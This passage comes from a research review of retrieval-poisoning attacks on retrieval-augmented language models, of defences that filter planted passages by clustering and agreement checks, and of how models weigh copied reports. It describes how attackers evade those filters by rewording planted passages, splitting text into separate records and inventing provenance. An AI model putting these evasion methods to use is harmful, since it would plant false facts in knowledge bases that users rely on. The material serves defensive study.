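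In the full benchmark, five models answered questions using 21 million Wikipedia passages plus the varied sets. About four of the six planted passages reached the top ten, and the models gave the attacker's answer for 15% to 22% of questions. These rates are far below PoisonedRAG's, partly because honest passages remained in the results and partly because of the exact matching.

Lee and Kim stress that the attack success rate leaves out refusals and wrong answers other than the attacker's, which together made up 47% to 66% of responses under attack. Such responses were already common without the attack. With one of the two retrievers, they made up 52% of Qwen2.5-72B's output without planted passages and 47% with them. The difference between a refusal and a wrong answer still matters for a system that stores its conclusions, because any wrong answer adds an error to the knowledge base, while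 a refusal adds nothing. With six planted passages among ten, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B gave the attacker's answer equally often, about 21% of the time, but Qwen declined to answer 36% of questions and GPT-OSS only 20%.

### Removing the tightest group

Several defences compare the retrieved passages with each other and remove any group whose members are suspiciously similar. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) divides the passages into two groups with *K-means clustering*. The program places two centre points among the vectors, assigns each passage to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its passages, and repeats until the groups stop changing. TrustRAG treats a tight group as suspect. Before deleting the group, it checks whether the members share enough wording, so that it does not remove genuine passages that happen to be grouped with a single planted one.

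In a second stage, the language model writes down what it already knows about the question, compares this with the surviving passages, discards what conflicts, and decides which source to trust. Zhou and colleagues ran PoisonedRAG against the system on Natural Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B answering from five retrieved passages. These are the attack success rates:

| Planted passages per question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
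|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Clustering filter only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| Both stages | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

A single planted passage has no group of similar passages for the filter to detect, so the filter mostly leaves it for the second stage. With five planted passages, the full system still answered 83% of questions correctly, even though hardly any genuine passages were left to answer from. Most of those answers must have come from the model's memory, since Llama had answered 70% of the questions correctly with no passages at all. It would have no such memory to draw on for questions about Pellow Valves.

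Kim and colleagues built RAGDefender to filter passages without calling a language model. It first estimates how many passages are planted. For questions that a single passage can answer, it splits the results into two clusters and picks out their five most heavily weighted words. If more than half of the passages contain most of those words, it assumes the larger cluster is planted. Otherwise, it assumes the smaller one is. For questions that need several passages, it counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the overall mean and median.

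After estimating that n passages are planted, RAGDefender lists the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages. It scores each passage by adding up the squared similarities of the listed pairs that include it, then deletes the n passages with the highest scores. Suppose the filter examines ten passages about Pellow Valves, six of them planted, and estimates the number correctly. The six planted passages form 15 pairs. If these are the 15 most similar, the filter deletes exactly the planted passages.

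The tests used between one and six planted passages for every honest one. On Natural Questions, with GPT-4o and four planted passages per honest one, RAGDefender held the attack success rate to 3% for each of three attacks. With RobustRAG, a voting defence, the rates were 84%, 55% and 54%. On MS-MARCO, with one planted passage per honest one, the rates were 2% for RAGDefender and 78% for RobustRAG. RAGDefender was also about twelve times faster.

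RobustRAG was unlikely to do well in this comparison because, even at a ratio of one to one, there were five planted passages and only one honest passage that contained the answer. The result shows that similarity can expose a planted majority that would win any vote. But the setting also suited RAGDefender, because the honest passages did not form a tight group that it could confuse with the planted one.

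Kim and colleagues tested the filter against attackers who knew about it. On MS-MARCO, with twice as many planted passages as honest ones, attacks using synonyms, paraphrases or a mixture of tactics succeeded on 8% to 13% of questions. But on HotpotQA with a small Llama model, the success rate rose from 8% with equal numbers of planted and honest passages to 82% with a hundred planted passages for every honest one.

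*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) describes a defence that retrieves ten passages instead of five, so that the planted ones have more to stand out against. It first drops any passage whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked one is at least 0.98. It then finds each remaining passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets the clustering threshold in the middle of the largest gap. In one example, five planted passages about the footballer Peter Schmeichel had nearest-neighbour distances of up to 0.36, and those of the other five started at 0.61. The threshold fell at 0.49, and the planted passages formed a cluster of their own.

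Each cluster of at least three passages gets a suspicion score,

S = r · log(n + 1) / (σ + ε),

where r is its similarity to the question, n its size, σ the average distance of its members from their centre, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GuardRAG deletes the highest-scoring cluster. With GPT-4o and five planted passages, the attack success rate was 8% on HotpotQA, 0% on Natural Questions and 2% on MS-MARCO, against 23% to 40% without a defence. With three planted passages it was 6%, 0% and 12%.

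Jiao and colleagues also tried to break up the planted cluster by splitting the five passages into groups of three and two. This barely helped the attacker, who succeeded on 6% of questions. GuardRAG deletes only one cluster but still removed 99% of those passages, so the two groups must usually have stayed close enough to merge. An attacker who could test passages against the defence succeeded on 23% of questions, and GuardRAG removed only 72% of the passages planted in that attack.

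### Searching for each answer separately

*ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) relies less on similarity between passages. The paper notes that planted passages made by different methods don't form a single cluster, and that many are close in meaning to honest ones. ShieldRAG first removes passages that share unusually few or unusually many words with the question. The model then answers from each remaining passage separately, and the system searches again for each answer. If one passage gives 1947 and another gives 1987, the system searches once for Pellow Valves and 1947 and once for Pellow Valves and 1987, leaving out the passages that produced those answers. The model then condenses the results and weighs them against its own knowledge.

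Wei and colleagues tested their filter on a mix of planted passages from three attack methods. With Llama 3.1 8B and five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 14% of HotpotQA questions, 5% of Natural Questions and 10% of MS-MARCO. Against TrustRAG, the rates were 21%, 13% and 14%. In a separate run, an attacker who knew the filter's word limits and could revise the passages ten times per question raised the HotpotQA rate from 20% to 27%.

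The second search seems to be the useful part. When Wei and colleagues allowed it to return passages already used, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 5% to 19%. But they planted at most five passages per question, so the second search could find only those that the first stage had discarded or missed. Even so, it returned at least one for 58% of questions. An attacker who planted twenty would leave many more for the second search, and a search for "Pellow Valves 1947" is the kind that would find them. The two honest pages about the company may already have been used in the first round.

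### Passages made to look unrelated

Chen, Wei and colleagues (September 2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, tested planted passages designed to defeat filters that compare passages with one another. The five passages for each question all support the same false answer but differ in style, wording and the reasons they give. One of them also casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer. For HotpotQA, the passages' average cosine similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.90 for PoisonedRAG's passages.

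Chen and colleagues ran both attacks against eight defences, using 100 questions from each of two sets and retrieving five passages per question. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three small open-weight models, for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

| Defence | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, Divide and Doubt |
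|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% | 4% | 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% | 4% | 19% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% | 58% | 81% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% | 32% | 38% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% | 82% | 83% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

SeCon-RAG also clusters passages. Astute RAG compares them with the model's own knowledge, and InstructRAG prompts the model to reason about which ones are useful. The RAGuard discussed here looks for unnatural text and for passages that match the question too closely. It is unrelated to the system of the same name that removes one passage at a time.

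The new passages gained most against defences that had stopped nearly all of PoisonedRAG's. TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG still have the lowest rates in the table, but most of this remaining protection probably came from their later stages, in which the model checks the passages for conflicts and, in TrustRAG, draws on its own knowledge. In a test with one of the three models, about 90% of the retrieved planted passages got through the clustering filter that both systems use. That fell to 43% when Chen and colleagues dropped the limits on shared wording.

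RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG did badly against both attacks because they need most passages to be honest, and planted passages filled nearly all five places. That probably also explains why RAGDefender's results were so far from the 3% that Kim and colleagues reported. Kim and colleagues assumed that the filter would always examine at least one honest passage, and their formulas never mark every passage as planted. If all five passages about Pellow Valves give 1947, RAGDefender deletes at most four, and the model answers from what is left.

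GuardRAG and ShieldRAG appeared after these tests, and neither paper tests the Divide and Doubt passages. GuardRAG's 23% against an attacker who could test passages on it suggests it would have some trouble with the Divide and Doubt passages.

### Honest reports that look like copies

A clustering filter treats a large group of similar passages as a sign of an attack, whereas an agreement check counts the same group as support for a claim. Honest reports can also form such groups, because newspapers reprint agency stories and encyclopedias describe the same town in nearly the same words.

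With nothing planted, TrustRAG's filter kept between 67% and 88% of honest passages, depending on the question set and the model that produced the vectors. Without the check on shared wording, it kept only about half. On Natural Questions with no attack, the filter alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 71% to 65%. Adding the second stage raised accuracy above 71%, but again partly by using information from the model's training.

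Jiao and colleagues measured the problem by adding paraphrases of correct passages to clean search results. GuardRAG removed 36% of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker might be able to get a true report removed without writing anything false, by posting reworded copies of it.

They also describe a case in which the filter could not separate planted passages from honest ones. When asked which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, the system retrieved five planted passages that named Montgomery County, four honest ones that correctly named Lehigh County, and an apartment listing. The nine passages about the town's location were close in meaning, although they named different counties. GuardRAG's threshold was 0.697, just under the cap of 0.702 above which it would have deleted nothing. It put the nine passages in one cluster and deleted them all. The model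 still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from memory, because only the apartment listing was left.

A better measure of similarity would not fully solve this. Bara's proof that reports alone cannot distinguish copies from independent confirmations covers any measure computed from the text. But a filter can keep one member of a *copy cluster*, a group of reports that it has linked as copies of one another, and discard the rest. GuardRAG already does this with near-identical passages, and when Jiao and colleagues added near-identical copies of correct passages, accuracy stayed at 90%. Applied to reworded copies, the same approach would cut the attacker's five passages about Pellow Valves to one. It would also cut two honest reports to one if they merely described the same register entry in similar words.

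## How much should a copied report weigh?

A filter that keeps one report from each copy cluster gives the others no weight. That is right for exact copies but too strict when two people each read the same register entry, because the second may read correctly what the first misread. Bara's paper defines when a report adds nothing, derives how much a partly redundant report adds, and tests the results on reports by a language model.

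### A report that adds nothing

Let Θ stand for the truth about a claim, R for the reports a system already holds, and Z for a new report. Bara defines a report that adds nothing as one for which

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left side is the *conditional mutual information*, the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. When it is zero, Z should not change that person's probability for the claim. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil extension", after the Sybil attack on computer networks, but an honest writer who passes on old news can also produce one.

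The definition does not depend on who wrote the report or how. Suppose an assistant holds an article that dates Pellow Valves to 1987. A translation of the article adds no evidence about the date, and neither does a ten-page essay based on it, as long as their writers had no other information about the date. A language model may not meet this condition. Even if told only to paraphrase the article, it might correct the date using something it learned in training, and the paraphrase would then contain information that the article lacks.

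There is also a limit on what many reports from one document can add together. If E is the document and Y is the whole set of reports derived from it, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

A hundred summaries of the register entry cannot provide more evidence about the founding year than the entry itself. A single summary may provide less, because its writer left something out or misread a figure, so a second summary can still help.

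### One observation, two right answers

Bara's proof that no one can tell copies from confirmations by the reports alone needs only two reports. The claim is equally likely to be true or false, and the first report is right with probability p > 1/2. The second report agrees with the first.

If the second report is a copy, the probability that the claim is true is still p. If its writer gathered the information separately and is just as accurate, the odds formula for independent reports gives

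p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

For p = 0.7, the right answer is 0.70 in the copied case and about 0.845 in the independent case. A rule that uses only the reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer, q. The right answers are about 0.145 apart, so q is at least half that distance, 0.072, from one of them. Answering 0.772 gives the same error in both cases, and any other answer increases the error in one of them. Choosing the answer at random does not help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.145. The proof assumes p is given, but a real system would have to estimate it.

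The unavoidable error grows with the number of reports. When three reports agree, the right answer is 0.70 if they are copies and 0.927 if they are independent, so any single answer is off by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases. With five reports, it is off by at least 0.14. These gaps matter most near a cut-off. A memory that stores claims with a probability of at least 0.8 should reject the copied pair and store the independent pair, but if it has only the reports, it will treat both pairs alike.

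If half of all agreeing pairs were copies, 0.772 would be the right answer for a pair picked at random. An operator could use that average for ordinary newspaper reprints, but an attacker can make every extra report on a chosen claim a copy. Bara accepts that similar wording is some evidence of copying, but the attacker also controls the wording. Better evidence has to come from outside the reports on that claim. For example, database researchers detect copying by looking for errors that two sources share across many other claims.

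### Why counting each origin once can be wrong

Suppose several clerks each work out Pellow Valves' revenue for 1990 from the same old ledger. The ledger may be wrong, and each clerk may also misread it. Every report contains the ledger's error, but each clerk's reading error is separate. In Bara's model, the ledger's error has variance σ² and each reading error has variance ν². The average of m reports then has an error variance of

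σ² + ν²/m.

More clerks reduce the second term but never the first. A single report has a variance of v = σ² + ν². Let r = σ²/v, the share of that variance that comes from the ledger, which is also the correlation between any two clerks' errors. Since σ² = rv and ν² = (1 − r)v, the variance of the average becomes

v[1 + r(m − 1)] / m.

The average of n independent reports of the same accuracy has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the m related ones are worth:

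n = m / [1 + r(m − 1)].

With 32 reports and a correlation r of 0.33, the divisor is 11.23 and the reports are worth about 2.9 independent ones. All 32 count in full when r is 0 and the ledger has no error, but they count as one when r is 1 and the clerks add no errors to the ledger's. For any r above zero, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, however many clerks there are.

| Reports from one origin | r = 0 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.81 | r = 1 |
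|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 32 | 32 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Upper limit | None | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1 |

Counting each origin once is exactly right only in the last column. At a correlation of 0.33, it discards almost two-thirds of the weight the 32 reports should have. Counting every report would be a much bigger mistake, because it overstates their combined weight about elevenfold.

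The formula is much older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied estimates with correlated errors and found that the upper limits on their combined precision tend to be "remarkably low". Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, restate their formula and list measured correlations between human experts. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual page sales from the same five facts, their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures probably overstate r, because r is the correlation between experts' errors, and forecasts also correlate when experts are right. Even so, they suggest that a tenth expert often adds little information.

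Bara stresses that the formula is exact only when the errors follow a normal distribution, all the reports are equally accurate, and every pair of reports has the same correlation. A claim that is simply true or false does not meet these conditions, so it needs a different model.

### Jurors who hear the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) addresses courtroom juries, whose members all hear the same witnesses. Condorcet's theorem, by contrast, suits jurors who each find their own evidence. Shared evidence can mislead even a perfect reasoner, for instance if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

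Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer would conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

In Dietrich and List's jury model, each juror has a better than even chance of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors cancels out individual misreadings, but it does not correct misleading evidence.

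Suppose the evidence points to the truth 80% of the time and each reader interprets it correctly 90% of the time. A single reader is then right 74% of the time. The table shows the probability that a claim with even starting odds is true when every reader accepts it.

| Readers who all agree | Shared evidence | Separate evidence, equally accurate readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 0.793 | 0.890 |
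| 3 | 0.799 | 0.958 |
| 10 | 0.800 | Over 0.999 |

The second reader adds something, the third adds very little, and the rest add practically nothing. The effective-number formula overstates their combined weight. The readers' errors have a correlation of 0.53, so by that formula ten readers are worth 1.7 independent ones. Using 1.7 as the number of reports in the odds formula gives a probability of about 0.86 instead of the correct 0.80.

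A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt exceeds 0.95 could never convict on evidence like this. Dietrich and List remark that even a unanimous jury of ten million might not be enough. They also show that in a very large jury, a unanimous vote is no more convincing than the majority expected from jurors of that ability. Likewise, an agreement check that required thirty reports instead of three would guard against misreadings of a shared trade directory, but not against a misprint in it.

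### When the same source is worth asking twice

Philosophers have also found cases in which a second report from the same source is worth more than one from a new source. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann (2002) consider an experimenter who does not know whether an instrument is fully reliable or gives readings at random. A second positive reading of the same quantity always makes the hypothesis more likely, whether it comes from the same instrument or another.

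In one example, a hypothesis starts with even odds and an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable. An unreliable instrument gives random readings, 20% of them positive. The first positive reading raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65. A second raises it to 0.77 if it comes from a separate instrument, and to 0.80 if it comes from the same one. An unreliable instrument would seldom give two positives in a row, so the second positive is also evidence that the instrument works, which makes the first reading more believable.

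This applies only to fresh readings. A photocopy of the first reading would agree with it whether or not the instrument worked. The result also assumes that unreliable sources behave randomly, whereas an attacker's website will give 1947 every time. In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, Claveau (2013) treats unreliable sources as systematically biased and finds that varied evidence regains its advantage. Claveau also finds exceptions when sources are only partly independent, though these depend on how one measures independence. Claveau and a co-author later concluded that preferring varied evidence is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. However, asking the same source again does not test a planted report.

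### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested how much repeated reports are worth with more than 20,000 calls to a small Haiku-class language model from Anthropic. For each invented company, a program drew a true quarterly revenue, usually between 300 and 700, added an error with a standard deviation of 50, and wrote a memo from the result. The memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. Each memo counts as an origin and each of the model's answers as a report. Because the companies were invented, the model could not know their revenue from training.

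Bara combined the reports in two ways. One method treats every report as independent. The other takes as input which memo each report came from and uses the ledger model above to allow for that memo's error. Each produces a 95% interval for the true revenue. *Coverage* is the share of companies whose true revenue falls inside the interval, so it should be close to 0.95.

With one memo per company, the coverage of the method that assumes independence fell from 0.940 with one report to 0.263 with thirty-two, where its typical error was 5.5 times its reported uncertainty. The coverage of the method that uses the reports' origins stayed between 0.850 and 0.940.

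Bara then fixed the number of reports at sixteen and varied the number of memos behind them. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the method that assumes independence and 0.860 for the one that knows the origins. The gap shrank as Bara added memos, and coverage was 0.927 for both methods when each report had its own memo. This is good evidence that the independence assumption caused the overconfidence, because the number of reports was the same throughout.

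The 0.860 is still too low for a method that accounted for the shared memo, because the method assumed that the model made new mistakes each time it read, when it tended to repeat them. Bara estimated a correlation of 0.72 between the reading errors in different answers about the same memo. Together with the memo's own error, that raises r from 0.33 to about 0.81, so thirty-two reports are worth only 1.2 independent ones. In the actual reports, averaging thirty-two reduced the error variance from 9,177 to 7,510, about as much as averaging 1.2 independent reports would.

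A method that also allowed for repeated mistakes had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. Bara decided to test this correction only after the simpler method had failed, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. However, Bara estimated the size of the correction from a separate set of 100 companies.

Counting each origin once was therefore nearly right when a single language model did all the reading, but it would be wrong for clerks who make separate mistakes. The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic task, so it cannot show whether readings by different models would be worth more. Its figures are also for numerical estimates and should not be applied directly to founding years.

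### A filter that followed the wording

In another test, Bara checked whether a text filter could detect how many memos a set of reports came from. Each of 200 invented companies had four reports, drawn either from one memo or from four. A program replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, worded either alike or differently across the reports, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. The filter then grouped the reports by the cosine similarity of their explanations. A perfect filter would have found as many groups as there were memos.

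Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.43. Changing the number of memos from one to four altered it by 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.045 to 0.120. Bara tuned the filter's threshold on other companies to balance its performance across the four combinations. The filter still merged 62% of pairs from different memos when their wording was alike, and separated 85% of pairs from the same memo when their wording differed. At every threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

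These errors also affected the final estimates. When the four reports came from one memo, wording them differently made the filter count them as more evidence than they were, and coverage fell by 0.125.

The design made part of this result inevitable, because the stock text contained nothing from the memos and so could not have revealed them. Bara calls the test a deliberately artificial stress test. It resembles an attack in which someone rewords planted copies until no trace of their origin remains. It is poor evidence about honest copying, where an unusual phrase or a repeated misprint may still identify the source.

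### What provenance can certify

If a trustworthy provenance record shows that a writer produced a report only from reports the system already holds, and had no other relevant information, the new report adds nothing and the system can ignore it, even if its text looks original. A record can also show that two reports have the same origin, but not how strongly their errors are correlated. Bara could estimate that correlation from companies whose true revenue was known, but an assistant that stores facts about obscure firms would rarely have such known answers.

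Proving that reports are independent is harder. Two articles about Pellow Valves may cite separate interviews with the founder's two sons, and a complete record would list two origins. If both sons learned the year from the same mistaken family story, both articles will give the wrong year. No record can rule out every hidden common cause. Bara's examples are separate datasets that sample the same population and separate sensors that pick up the same noise from their surroundings.

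Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if AI agents share a way of representing what they read, and it leaves out something needed to judge correctly, their error rate has a floor that adding more agents cannot lower. They also prove that no analysis of these agents' answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one. In their example, three AI reviewers recommend 200 of 1,000 papers. Unless the reviewers err independently, their recommendations fit equally well with human experts accepting all of the 200 or none of them. To find out, the experts have to read some of the papers. Likewise, an operator who wants to know how often agreement between sources puts false entries in a knowledge base must check a sample of entries against something other than the reports that supported them.

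Provenance can also be false. Once a system gives more weight to independent reports, publishers have a reason to hide what they copied, and an attacker with five rewordings of one article can invent a different interview as the source of each. These false claims may influence a model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the claimed source of evidence changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing in the transcript authenticates that source.

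Authentication would prevent some of this deception, but a digital signature can prove only that a certain website published an article, and the website's owner may have made the story up. An attacker who can easily create several signed origins can still carry out a Sybil attack, using multiple origins instead of multiple reports. Bara therefore notes that something must limit the creation of origins, such as identity checks or trusted hardware.

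Some honest sources cannot disclose their provenance. A journalist with two confidential informants may want to prove that they are different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography might let someone prove that two lists of origins do not overlap while keeping both lists secret. The lists would still have to be truthful, and Bara leaves open how to give sources an incentive to be honest about provenance.

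Bara recommends combining reports conservatively when nobody knows how they are related. If two reports of accuracy 0.7 agree, the cautious probability is 0.70, the same as if one had copied the other. This keeps a planted pair out of a memory that requires a probability of 0.8, but it also keeps out a true claim that two reporters checked separately if they cannot prove they did.

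## Do language models discount copies unaided?

Language models often do not discount copies unaided. Small and mid-sized open-weight models tend to give repeated text extra weight, even when all of it comes from one source. Two much stronger models from 2026 weighed related reports almost perfectly, but their prompts included an exact description of how the reports were related.

### Repetition against a better source

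In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether repetition can outweigh a source's reputation. They built 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one detail about an invented person, company or building, so the models could not know the answer from training. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, social media user or private person. The study covered 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and have 3 to 72 billion parameters.

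The researchers measured a model's preference for a source by how much the probability of that source's answer, A, changed when they added the attributions:

preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables alone).

Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals, but repetition reversed this. Suppose a government register dates Pellow Valves to 1987 and a social media user's table gives 1947. Showing the user's table a second time, under the same username, shifted preferences towards the user's answer by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 models then favoured it. Attributing the second copy to a different user produced a similar shift of 34 points. Repeating the text mattered much more than naming a second source. When the researchers showed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points and the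 models kept favouring the government.

Trusting two users over one agency might be reasonable if the users had learned the year separately, but that reason doesn't apply when the same user is counted twice. The researchers also told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the answer. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference.

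The models had to choose an answer immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first. In a separate test without repetition, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most models still put most of their probability on one of the two conflicting answers, although nothing in the tables showed which was correct.

### Why paraphrases help in one experiment and not in another

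Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found that paraphrases of one document can change a model's answer more often than separate documents can. The study introduced GroupQA, a set of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with about nine web paragraphs for each. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then added up to ten documents that supported the opposite answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one.

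| Model | Changed answer, different documents | Changed answer, paraphrases | Documents needed, different | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The last two columns are averages over only the questions on which the model changed its answer, and they show the opposite pattern from the first two. When different documents changed an answer, they did so faster than paraphrases, but a longer run of paraphrases eventually changed more answers. For Llama-3.1-70B, paraphrases overtook different documents after the first one or two.

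Some of the paraphrases' advantage may have come from clearer writing, because a language model wrote them, while the different documents were paragraphs taken from web pages. One paragraph in the dataset, listed as evidence that the diamond industry does not help mining regions, is just a bibliographic reference to an article about Liberia.

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found almost no benefit from copies or paraphrases. They asked models 1,900 questions about fictional events, which the models could almost never answer without documents. They supplied one to five documents with each question, and had used GPT-4o to confirm that each original document was enough to answer it. The table gives the share of correct answers. The last column comes from a separate test on a partly different set of questions.

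| Model | One document | Five exact copies | Five paraphrases | Five documents of different kinds | One encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53% | 53% | 57% | 77% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 66% | 67% | 87% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 72% | 72% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 68% | 68% | 80% | 82% |

The five different documents were a news story, a social media post, a company document, a blog post and an encyclopedia article. Ross and colleagues credit the variety for the improvement and show that the improvement persists when no document contains the answer's exact wording. But an encyclopedia article alone did nearly as well as all five, and slightly better with Gemma. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from adding one document that was easier to understand, not from agreement among the five.

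In GroupQA, the extra documents contradicted an answer the model had already given, so repetition could add weight to one side. In the fictional questions, nothing contradicted the correct answer. A model that had missed it in one document gained little from reading the same document again, but a different document might state it more plainly. Planted passages are more like the extra documents in GroupQA, since they have to outweigh either genuine reports or the model's memory. The lack of benefit from copies in the fictional questions is therefore no evidence that a model would resist an attack.

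Naphade also ran a test closer to a poisoned corpus, in which the model started with one document on each side. The models then changed their answers less often. With Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of extra paraphrases shrank faster than the effect of extra different documents, but in smaller models paraphrases sometimes still had the larger effect. Keeping even one dissenting report among the retrieved passages may therefore reduce the effect of copies, though it does not remove it.

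### The same words in more records

An attacker may not need copies. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) presented four 40-word extracts from one document either as one 160-word record or as four separate records, keeping the words and their order the same. They measured how the model divided its probability between two fixed answers, one of which the extracts supported.

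Splitting the text into four records raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging extracts from four separate sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. These ranges cover four small open models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral-7B) on two sets of questions.

Part of the effect came from formatting, since four records have more headings and numbers than one. To control for this, Liu and colleagues gave every prompt six numbered slots and the same total length. The 160 words filled either one slot or four. All 16 effects remained positive, but they shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, and four were too uncertain to rule out zero. An ordinary retrieval system adds a heading to every passage, so in practice both parts of the effect would occur together.

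The operator's choice of passage length can therefore affect security. If a system cuts articles into short passages, one long false article about Pellow Valves can enter the prompt as four records. If it joins passages from different websites under one heading, it may weaken honest reports that support one another.

The effect was less regular when the researchers used invented product claims. They used four texts in different styles, all based on one campaign brief, and another four based on separate tests of the product. They kept the six-slot format and compared the influence of four records with that of one. A positive number means that four records had more influence.

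| Model | Four texts from one brief | Four texts from separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 points | −4.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 points | +5.4 points |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 points | +15.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 points | +3.0 points |

With Qwen3-8B, separating the texts from one brief helped their side, while separating the genuinely different tests slightly hurt theirs. The average loss was 4.3 points, but separating the tests gained their side 41 points with the records in one order and lost it 50 with the order reversed. Such behaviour would be hard to correct just by telling the model how many records to count.

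Plain copies had a more consistent effect. In all six models that the researchers tested, four copies of one source's text moved the probability towards that source's side by 9 to 52 points. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

### Recognising a shared origin and using it

A model may know that two reports share an origin but still count both. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) studied this gap between recognising a fact about the evidence and using it. They wrote 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed and tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-6 Sol. In one request, they asked the model which source had been right more often in the past. In another, which didn't include the model's answer to the first, they asked it to decide between the conflicting reports.

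The table gives results for five of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns show how many percentage points the models' choices moved when the researchers changed only that feature of the evidence.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Effect of swapping the sources' track records | Effect of separate rather than shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
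| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All five models could nearly always identify the more reliable source, but the two Qwen models almost never used that information when choosing. GPT-5.4 used track records little, but its choices depended strongly on whether the reports were based on separate evidence.

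GPT-6 Sol's 0.7 is weak evidence that it ignored shared origins, because that test also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence. The model followed track records so closely that shared origins probably could not have changed its choices much. In a simpler comparison, two messengers passed on either the same original record or two separate ones. This difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points, GPT-5.4's by 75 and Qwen3.5-27B's by 59. Repeating one message moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second messenger pass on the same record moved them by 6.

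So these models can take into account that sources share an origin when the prompt states it clearly, but they do not always do so. A medical study by Krishna and colleagues found that models gave too much credit to papers from the same trial even though they recognised the connection. Shao and co-authors cite this study in their work on counting, discussed below.

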